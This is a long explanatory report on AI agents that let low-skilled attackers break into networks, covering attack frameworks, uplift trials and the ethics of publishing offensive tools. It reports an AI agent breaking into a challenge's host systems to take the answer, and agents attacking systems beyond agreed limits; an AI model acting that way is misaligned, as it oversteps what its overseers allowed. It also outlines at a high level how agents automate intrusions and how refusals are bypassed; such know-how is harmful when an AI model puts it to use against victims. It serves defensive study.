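# AI-enabled hacking by low-skilled attackers and the ethics of publishing offensive capability

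## Attack skills, hacking tools and AI agents

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence, chiefly large language models, to break into computer systems. A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes text and computer code on request. Experienced hackers use these models to work faster. With the right software, the same models can also take a goal in ordinary language and pursue an intrusion largely by themselves, which lets people attempt attacks they could not have managed before. Some of that software comes from security researchers who want to help defenders and must decide how much of it to publish.

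### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. Vulnerabilities can enter a system at any point from design to installation, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of such flaws. As IEEE, the engineers' professional association, points out, a vulnerability causes harm only if someone is capable of exploiting it and has a way to reach it.

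An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit for it can both be hard, but copying a finished exploit takes almost no effort. The most valuable exploits work against zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The *penetration testing* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests that often involve real attacks on real systems, with the tools that actual attackers use. Most testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) explain in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a vulnerability assessment is usually automatic and stops at listing the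 weaknesses. A penetration tester goes on to exploit them, mostly by hand. The same tools work equally well for criminals, who attack without permission.

### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a computer system takes a series of steps. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 15 goals. Slightly older work counts 14 because MITRE split the evasion of defences into two goals in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). A rougher division is enough for this section.

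The attacker begins by finding a target and learning who works there, which programs and versions the organisation runs, and which of its machines are reachable from the internet. Little of this is secret, but gathering it was slow, and knowing which details mattered took experience.

The attacker then has to get in. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes two common ways. One is to steal a legitimate user's password, often with a deceptive message, which takes good writing in the victim's language and a sense of what the victim will believe. The other is to exploit a software vulnerability. To exploit a previously unknown one, called a zero-day, an attacker had to understand how programs fail and write code that turned the failure into access. Finding a single zero-day can take an expert months.

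An intruder who has just broken into a network often has only an ordinary user's rights. MITRE notes that these are often enough to explore the network but not to achieve the attacker's goal, so the next step is to gain higher privileges. This used to require detailed knowledge of operating systems and of the mistakes administrators make when setting them up.

The valuable data may well be on another machine, so the attacker has to move through the network from one computer to the next. This step, called lateral movement, demanded the most improvisation. Company networks differ, and the intruder has to work out the layout from inside while avoiding detection by monitoring software. Finally, the attacker copies data out, or uses ransomware to encrypt the victim's files and demands money to restore them. This step also requires judging which data are worth paying for.

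*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates how much work cyberattacks take. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat thirteen notorious attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax data breach. The study used an older seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has a separate stage for preparing the malicious code but none for privileges or lateral movement. It counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total cost.

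| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of estimated cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit and other malicious code | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Makes use of the vulnerability | 10% | 4 of 13 |
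| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control | Communicates with the captured machines | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 18% | 5 of 13 |

So more than half of the effort came before anything malicious reached the victim. The last figure depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, without which the share drops to 11%. These estimates come from a handful of experts, with only one or two assessing each attack, and they concern famous operations, which probably took far more effort than everyday crime. They also count working days for someone who already has the skills, and a beginner might never have finished some of these stages.

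### Why skill kept the numbers down

A chain of steps like this fails if any one step fails. Somebody who could write a convincing email but couldn't find their way around someone else's network got no further than the first machine. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that traditionally only the most technically sophisticated attackers could work across the whole sequence, but that this is no longer so. The study is based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because the company had enough detail about them. They are good evidence of what some attackers now do with AI, but much weaker evidence of how common such attackers are.

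Few criminals have ever invented new attacks. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, call the number of people with the skills, training and organisational support to do so "tiny". But they add that once someone understands a flaw, others can automate the attack on it and give the resulting tool to almost anyone.

There have long been far more people who use hacking tools than people who make them. A low-skilled attacker is someone who wants to break into systems but could not do so without tools made by others. The usual, rather contemptuous name, script kiddie, dates from the late 1980s. From about 2006 such people could buy exploit kits, packages that try a set of ready-made exploits on a victim's computer, and at least one seller included technical support. Others rented an attack as a service. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*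 contrasts these users with advanced groups that find or buy zero-days and then stay inside a network for a long time.

Attackers did not need much skill to do serious damage. In October 2015, as Collier and Clayton recount, teenagers stole customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider, using a method that had existed since before they were born. TalkTalk told its customers that the criminals were "very smart" and their attacks increasingly sophisticated, but the regulator fined the company £400,000 for neglecting the most basic security. Such targets were common. The British government estimated in 2011 that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided.

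The TalkTalk statement also illustrates a problem with the evidence. Almost everyone involved in a cybercrime gains from making it sound difficult. The victim looks less negligent, the police have an excuse if they fail to catch anyone and get more credit if they succeed, security companies have something to sell, and the attackers impress their friends. Collier and Clayton conclude that readers can learn very little about attackers' skill from reports that call a cybercrime "sophisticated". Anyone measuring how far AI has lowered the skill barrier therefore needs to avoid overestimating how high it was before.

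Ready-made tools still handled only the situations their makers had foreseen. If the target ran a different version of the software, or the tool printed an error, a low-skilled attacker could not adapt and usually moved on to someone else. Many launched generic attacks in large numbers and hoped a few would succeed. An exploit also stopped working on any machine whose owner had installed the software vendor's fix. Happe and colleagues similarly say that the skill needed to run professional tools and interpret their output limited who could use them.

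### From language model to agent

A language model alone does not remove that limit. It can explain an error message, but the user still has to run the command, notice that something went wrong and know what to ask next.

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reacting to the results. Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with a layer of fairly ordinary code, called a scaffold or harness. Rodriguez and colleagues used a simple scaffold to test models on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player proves a break-in by finding a hidden text string on a practice system. A controller program gives the model a description of the task, and the model answers with a command. The controller runs the command on a practice machine and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. The loop ends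 when the model has solved the task or used up its 30 turns. An attack framework is a scaffold that connects a model to hacking tools in this way, so that agents can pursue an intrusion goal.

The loop reads each tool's output and decides what to run next, which low-skilled attackers could not do themselves. It also makes an agent different from an exploit, which is code written for a single concrete target. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students penetration testing. A conventional tool mostly gives the same result each time, while an agent may take a different route on every run. Users can also make an agent more capable by replacing its model with a newer one, without changing the scaffold.

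The models have improved quickly. In February 2024, Hamin and Scott saw no evidence yet that a system built on a language model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. Happe and colleagues report that by the spring of 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had watched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

### Closed and open-weight models

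Who runs the model makes a great difference. A closed model stays on computers that its maker controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The maker can record the requests, block some of them and ban customers who break the rules. Anthropic could see the misuse by the 832 accounts it banned and stop it, but the misuse had already happened.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. Its maker cannot see how people use their copies or cut off their access. Many such models have built-in refusals, but users can bypass or remove them. The main restraint is hardware, since the largest models need expensive machines. Until recently this limited attackers somewhat, because only the leading closed models could conduct a penetration test by themselves. Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small models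 achieve competitive results. If that holds up, the controls makers place on their own services will address a shrinking part of the problem.

Defenders also have reasons to want open weights. After an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. The model's safeguards against hacking hindered them, so they switched to an open-weight model.

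### Dual use

The Hugging Face case is an example of dual use, where the same capability serves both defence and attack, because investigating a break-in looks a lot like committing one. Hamin and Scott similarly found that at most stages of an intrusion, the code or text that would help a hacker closely resembles what people ask for in harmless work, which makes it hard to design safeguards that stop one and allow the other. For example, a program that lists every machine on a network is useful both to the administrator who protects them and to an intruder who has just got in.

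Other sciences have dual-use problems too, and the idea of special oversight for dangerous research comes from biology. Happe and colleagues see cost as an important difference. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which keeps many people out, whereas an existing language model is cheap to start using and each further use costs very little.

Hamin and Scott split the question of how far AI removes the need for skill into two: whether it makes capable attackers better, and whether it adds new attackers who could not have taken part before. Better spies are a problem for governments and others with sensitive systems to guard. Many new, moderately competent criminals would mean more attacks, and Hamin and Scott doubt that most organisations would cope well, since there is little sign that existing criminals have already exploited all the available weaknesses.

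A researcher who demonstrates such a capability also has to decide what to publish. They can describe the result in a paper, or also release the code, prompts and data behind it. Hackers have a long tradition of full disclosure, which means publishing a vulnerability without waiting for the software's maker to fix it, so that defenders have to act. Happe and colleagues contrast this with the principle of doing no harm, under which a researcher should withhold a tool that lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. To apply that principle, the researcher needs some idea of how much the tool would help someone with no skill.

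## How attack agents replace technical skill

How much an attack framework helps an unskilled attacker depends on which parts of an intrusion it automates. The best-known framework is ARTEX. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and criminals soon adopted it.

### From a goal to an intrusion

The user enters a target and an objective, such as breaking into a company's network. ARTEX and a similar framework, Cairn, then pass the job to several agents. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the agents develop a plan, search for vulnerabilities and use hacking tools to test possible ways in. They share their findings and change tactics when something fails.

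Suppose the objective is a company's customer records. One agent might list the company's systems that anyone on the internet can reach, while another checks whether any of them runs out-of-date software. If one does, a third agent tries to get in through it, and the result goes into the shared record. If the attempt fails, the framework tries something else. If it succeeds, the next round of planning starts from inside the network.

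The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how ARTEX turns goals in ordinary language into commands, which specialised agents run with almost no human input once the objective is set. Check Point Research, part of a security company, watched this from inside attackers' consoles. Its analysts found that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to find vulnerabilities, exploit them and keep going (Gibson, *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, 2026).

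The software around the model can be small. Happe and Cito's *Cochise* (2026), a harness for penetration-testing experiments, has only 630 lines of code, so most of its ability comes from the model and existing hacking tools.

### The skills that agents supply

A beginner with ordinary hacking tools still lacks several things, most obviously knowledge. Language models contain a lot of it, because so much about old vulnerabilities is public. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a notorious flaw from 2017 in a web application and wrote working code to exploit it, without looking anything up. A beginner would have had to know that the flaw existed, suspect that this application had it and find out how to exploit it.

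An attacker may know what to do next but not how to do it. For example, they may realise that they need to search the network but not know which program does that, how to run it or which of its two hundred lines of output matter. An agent runs the commands and interprets the output for them.

Recovering from errors is probably the hardest of these skills to replace. Cybersecurity Dive describes an attacker investigated by Amazon who used one AI tool to plan attacks and write code and another to move around inside networks. When a plan met resistance, the attacker struggled to write new exploit code or debug the failed attempt, which Amazon took as further evidence of a novice.

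Agents have become better at adapting when an attempt fails. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was much more likely to change its approach instead of repeating one that had failed. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists rapid changes to failed requests among the common signs of an agent at work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reaches the conclusion in its title. In earlier experiments, people with AI assistants had mostly struggled.

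Coordinating an intrusion also means keeping track of which machines are under control, which passwords work where, and which leads nobody has followed yet. In a framework, the shared record holds this information, and it can do so for several victims at once. According to the FBI, small groups can now run simultaneous intrusions on a scale previously out of their reach.

Attack agents make up for a lack of technical skill with persistence. Low-skilled attackers in the past usually moved on after the first error message. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article by the security consultancy TrustedSec, attributes the success of ARTEX and similar frameworks to the number and breadth of attempts they can make, including follow-up attempts, rather than to new exploits. Software that runs all night may succeed with a method that works one time in fifty, which would be useless to a person who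 gives up after five tries.

### Incalmo and the newer models

A 2025 experiment separated some of these skills by testing language models with and without Incalmo, a toolkit that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built to help models attack networks of many machines. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. Without the toolkit, no model completed an attack, and the best result was a single stolen file. With it, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more, Anthropic reported in June 2025.

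In Incalmo, the model chose high-level actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialised code carried them out. This mattered because the models could often plan a sensible attack but got individual commands wrong, and such mistakes can easily make a long attack fail.

The test was easier than a real attack. The networks had no active defences, all the vulnerabilities were already known, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. The researchers therefore supplied part of the skill when they built the toolkit, and anyone who ran Incalmo could then use it, much as buyers of exploit kits had used the skill of the kits' makers.

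*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) later extended the test to 40 networks. With the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of them, while the best earlier system using the same model did so in 3. This is a less demanding measure than full compromise, so the 37 cannot be compared directly with the earlier five out of ten. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

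The team also studied why earlier systems had failed. Leading models with expert instructions but no toolkit carried out only 1% to 30% of the tasks an attack required, and they spent some of their effort on things unrelated to the goal. Incalmo's design mattered more than the size of the model, and even a small, cheap model succeeded on most of the networks when it used Incalmo.

Newer models need much less help. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5, with only a command line and standard tools, completed a simulation of the Equifax breach in two of five trials. Sonnet 3.5 never located the target machines in that test. It searched its own computer, then stopped with the conclusion that the environment was too restricted. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the comparison. Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at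 Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that the models were improving faster than he had expected.

The change since then has been larger. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) says that two years before Claude Mythos Preview completed its 32-step attack, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. AISI had directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise, the 630-line harness, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with newer models.

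Models increasingly have the expertise that researchers once had to write into toolkits, but frameworks still matter, especially for attackers who use cheaper models. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, notes that the attackers behind the recent ARTEX campaigns used open-weight models of middling ability. If a good framework can make up for a weaker model, keeping the strongest models away from criminals protects less than it might seem to.

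### What the attacker still needs

In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says these frameworks mean an attacker now needs only intent. That may be nearly true of getting into a badly protected network, but it's an exaggeration for crime as a whole.

Agents cost money to run. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them the 32-step attack on a company network. Each doubling of the computing budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model. The sums need not be large, since the FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models. Other attackers don't pay for the models they use. According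 to Sabin, Amazon reported that attackers had used ARTEX to steal access to AI models and then ran further attacks on the stolen accounts.

The attacker also needs computers to run the framework and has to secure them. TrustedSec warns that running such a framework creates its own attack surface. Several ARTEX users evidently secured their machines poorly. Vehent notes that CrowdStrike recovered settings and session histories from the operators' own servers. Amazon's CJ Moses reported that the company's decoy sensors captured requests from ARTEX agents in October and early November 2026, and that these requests contained the agents' operating memory. Security researchers at Cisco Talos have collected many logs of attackers' instructions to AI tools, which the tools had left on the machines that ran them. Unlike an experienced criminal, a beginner might not realize that such traces can lead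 to arrest.

An agent can copy a database, but somebody still has to find a buyer or frighten the victim into paying, and then collect the money without being traced. These tasks require criminal contacts and nerve more than technical knowledge, though they matter less to attackers who only want to disrupt. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that measuring what a model can do is not enough to measure risk, because evaluators also have to ask whether attackers will adopt it and how much harm they could do with it.

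### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Earlier tools also spread skill from experts to beginners. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are different because their actions, impact and users are all indeterminate at once, meaning that nobody can list or limit any of the three in advance.

An agent can take different steps each time it runs, so reviewers can't reliably predict its actions. They also can't reliably explain those actions afterwards, because the model may make up reasons when asked. The maker of a harness has even less control once users replace the model.

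An agent's impact is not fixed in advance because the agent has an abstract goal and a broad set of tools. The OpenAI agent that breached Hugging Face was supposed to solve a capture-the-flag challenge, but it broke into the systems behind the challenge and took the answer. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

Attack agents require so little skill and money that it is impossible to determine who might use them. Penetration testers traditionally trained for a long time, and their training also taught them professional ethics. People who skip that training miss the instruction in ethics and may be unable to judge whether the agent is doing what they asked.

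Happe and colleagues accept that each property has appeared in earlier tools. Their examples are fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input to find faults; Nessus, which scans networks for vulnerabilities; and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. The table adds attack agents for comparison.

| Tool | Actions | Impact | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Open: nobody knows what it will find | Limited: produces only a list of faults | Limited: needs substantial computing infrastructure |
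| Nessus in a power plant | Limited by the rules of the test | Open: a scan may upset fragile equipment | Limited: few people have access |
| Metasploit | Limited to a chosen set of exploits | Limited: the operator picks the target | Open: greatly widened access to exploits |
| Attack agent | Open | Open | Open |

They argue that when only one property is open, limits on the others can compensate. Many people could use Metasploit, for example, but defenders could read its list of exploits and fix the flaws those exploits used. Defenders can't do this for an agent, because no such list exists.

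Two other systems fit this pattern. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM agents security duality* that machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found and exploited vulnerabilities without human help. Their actions were hard to foresee, but the contest limited their impact and who could use them. MITRE's Caldera, a program that automates attacks on networks, is free, so almost anyone can obtain it. But it chooses from a fixed library of more than 1,000 actions, and Singer and colleagues found that it made little headway on ten of their networks.

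Happe and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the three properties cannot be derived from one another. Low prices partly explain why beginners can use agents, but the larger reason is surely that agents choose their own actions. If so, open actions help produce open users, and a harness that allowed only a short list of actions would probably be less useful to beginners too.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, states that the frameworks have increased the speed and scale of attacks but have not changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Fixing a known flaw still keeps an agent from using it, as it does a person with Metasploit, so the claim that older defenses no longer work goes too far. Defenders do, however, have less time to fix flaws.

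### Where attack agents fail

Agents are noisy. A careful human intruder might spend days avoiding attention, but Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, observes that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes a test in which the company ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud, among decoys that no legitimate user would have reason to touch. Every run touched at least one decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells such decoys and set up the test itself, so results may well be less impressive on other networks, but the FBI also describes the traffic as noisy.

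An alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that criminals who want money may only need to get the valuable data out before anyone stops them. The lack of stealth is therefore a serious weakness against a company with staff on duty at night, but it matters much less against a small firm that doesn't check its alerts over the weekend.

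Runs also stall. In the older systems that Singer and colleagues examined, accumulated output got in the way of later steps, and the problem grew as the attack went on. Agents can also waste effort on false leads. Landymore (2026) reports in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now* that researchers at the Danish firm Baldur misled ARTEX into attacking the machine it was running on, which used up computing time that a real attacker would have had to pay for. A skilled operator would probably notice a problem like this and step in, whereas a beginner would see only that the agent was busy.

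An attack framework's performance depends on the model it uses. Singer and colleagues could not test some of OpenAI's models because the company's safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks. The open-weight models they tried, versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3, failed to follow instructions or run commands correctly. The open-weight models used in the recent ARTEX attacks evidently performed better.

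So far attackers have mostly used the frameworks against known weaknesses. Meyers says there is "nothing new under the sun" in the flaws that ARTEX exploits, and Vehent found no zero-days in the recent campaigns. This limits the harm only partly, because so many known flaws go unfixed. The Equifax intruders, for example, used a flaw that had been public for two months.

The limit may not last either. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview can find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into the building blocks of exploits and combine these into complete attacks. That used to be work for the small group of experts who made tools for everyone else.

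## Experiments on how much AI helps unskilled attackers

Researchers measure this help as uplift, which is the share of people who succeed at a task with AI minus the share who succeed without it. If 5 in 100 beginners can break into a practice system with only a search engine, and 25 in 100 can with a chatbot as well, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's plan to run controlled trials comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. The developer's danger threshold is "material uplift" beyond what public research and tools already offer. The reviewers criticize the developer for never specifying how much uplift counts as material.

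### Why a model's own score does not measure uplift

Most studies test a model alone, usually on capture-the-flag challenges, and count how many it solves. No beginner takes part, so the score doesn't measure how much a beginner would gain from using the model.

Language models can do well on written biology tests yet give novices little help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without a language model. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

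In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 competitors in a 24-hour hacking competition on a university campus. They studied 2,299 of the messages these players exchanged with it. Poor prompts and missing context often held the players back more than the model's reasoning did, and beginners tended to repeat the same request, hoping for a better answer. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, for $96 in model fees. The agents' scores alone would overstate what most of these students could do with AI.

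An AI agent's score when tested alone can also underestimate what people can do with its help. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent working alone never got past the outer part of a practice network, but most of the penetration testers who worked with the same agent did.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The largest trial on hacking is one that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, and randomly gave half of them access to AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may well differ from those who don't.

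The participants had up to eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a practice intrusion from start to finish. The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used leading chatbots of the period, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size.

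An invented example shows why an 18-point gain can still be this uncertain. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it. The gap is 17.5 points, but the usual margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or 35 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it subtracts one uncertain number from another. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots helped novices finish an attack, but it isn't evidence that they failed to help.

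The near-total failure on the harder chains is more informative. If a 2025 chatbot could make an ordinary person a competent intruder, some of the 157 participants should have completed those chains in eight hours.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but didn't improve their performance evenly across the whole attack. This matters for crime because many would-be attackers presumably give up early.

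AI also seemed to save time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison excludes everyone who failed, so it may understate the time saved. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have raised the AI group's average completion time.

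Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals slowed participants down, so the trial measured how much help people get from models with safeguards. An equally capable model without safeguards might have helped an attacker more.

### The retest with agents

RAND then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen and colleagues found that it solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed. The model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

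RAND used newer models than the trial did. It also used Claude Code, an agent that can carry out tasks itself, whereas people in the trial had to act on a chatbot's advice themselves. Because RAND made both changes at once, its results can't show how much each contributed.

Other experiments suggest that both the model and the agent framework matter. Tang and colleagues combined four frameworks with three Claude models of different strength. All the frameworks did about equally badly with the weaker models, but their design made a large difference with stronger ones. Agents that could plan far ahead and work interactively with their tools did best. Newer models also brought large gains to Cochise, a very small harness, which is further evidence that the model matters.

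The retest had no novices and no comparison group, so it was not a second randomised trial. It involved only researchers who already knew the challenges and could, for example, tell a hung process from a slow one, which a beginner might not be able to do. At least one run also had a head start, because the model benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning that victims who only partly clean up after a break-in may be easy for the next agent to compromise.

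The retest was another test of AI working alone, but it's more useful than most because RAND already knew how people did on the same challenges. Nearly everyone failed in eight hours, while an agent succeeded in one hour with no expert guidance, and the missing comparison group can hardly explain that difference. It is still unknown how many novices would install the agent, give it a sensible goal and notice when it had stopped. RAND accepts that some non-technical people would still find the installation daunting, but expects this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help with it.

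### Smaller studies of beginners

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues measured how far novices got, not only whether they finished. They designed eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt and divided each into steps. Some participants were given code written by mid-2025 models, while others had only the internet. Across 38 novices and 101 attempts, participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the gain could be slight or fairly large, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

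A second analysis, which treated each task as one data point, was less clear. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it. A 50% chance would mean no effect, and the interval included 50%, which isn't surprising with only eight tasks. Che and colleagues also found that the ten models they tested rarely refused to help, and that most of them wrote code that worked.

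Weaker performers gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed nearly half the gap to the best performers. Some of this gain may not come from the code, since people who do badly once often do better the next time whatever help they get. The result does fit RAND's tentative finding that AI helps novices more than people with technical backgrounds. However, an intruder who gets one step further with help may still fail to complete the attack.

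The study that followed a beginner most closely, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), had one participant, a computer science student who is also one of the two researchers. The student used an agent framework for almost a year, mostly with two older Claude models. The student had worked in IT for about six years but had never taken part in a hacking competition or a penetration test.

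The student used the framework to solve four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The fifth remained unsolved after twenty attempts and ten hours. On one of the easier challenges, the agent couldn't use a necessary tool properly, so the student had to do part of the work by hand and took seven hours. Competitors who answered a survey reported averaging less than two hours on it. The hardest reverse-engineering challenge took the student four hours, while the few respondents who gave a time for it averaged nearly eight.

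The student typically tried more approaches than the other competitors but spent less time on each. The student said the framework helped mainly by showing where to start. RAND saw a similar early gain among its novices. But one experienced IT worker can't represent beginners in general, and many of the 29 surveyed competitors used AI themselves, so the comparison doesn't measure uplift.

Results from a much larger competition suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over three days in November 2025. Experienced teams gained a lot and less-skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

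Nobody assigned these teams at random, so those with agents may already have been keener or more skilled. The result also depends on which teams are counted. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, the AI teams' solve rate is 3.2 times as high among all active participants, but only 1.7 times as high among teams that had completed a challenge. The contest is still a reason not to assume that AI always helps the least skilled most.

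### What practised testers gain

The newest trial, from November 2026, is the best evidence on people using AI agents, but none of its participants were novices. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience, paired them by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code with a cheap DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice company, whose internal networks sat behind a firewall and could be reached only through a more exposed outer zone.

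All 40 testers broke into the outer zone. Thirteen of the 20 with AI went on to find weaknesses in the internal networks, compared with three of the 20 without it. The groups were small, so the margin of error is wide, but this difference of 50 percentage points is far larger than anything RAND saw with chatbots. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI found more weaknesses and scored higher, but the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. The model fees were roughly $8 per participant, or about 5% of what each earned.

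The agent alone found 22 weaknesses, more than the average tester in either group, but all of them were in the outer zone. It kept working on one application that led nowhere. One tester's agent stalled on the same application, but the tester sent it to a different one, and from there it reached the internal network. When another tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it later got through. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

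These interventions took a sentence or two, but the people who made them had some idea of what was worth trying. An unskilled attacker could say "keep going" just as easily, but would find it harder to pick a better target. This may be why AI helps beginners most with short tasks and skilled people most with long ones. If so, beginners should catch up as agents get better at choosing their own direction. RAND's retest suggests this, at least on simpler targets.

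Testers with AI also lost some control over what they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 attacked at least one system outside the limits they had agreed to, compared with two of the 20 without AI. This is serious for a professional. A criminal may not care about such limits, but could end up attacking victims they never chose.

### Simulated company networks

AISI tests how far AI agents get with no human guidance beyond an initial instruction. Attacking its practice network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricted access, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, averaged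 16.

The average is more informative than the three successes, because each additional step an agent completes is one that an unskilled user doesn't have to. But a user whose agent stops at step 22 would need to be fairly skilled to finish the remaining ten. The models also started with access to the network, so the result is little evidence of whether they could break in from outside.

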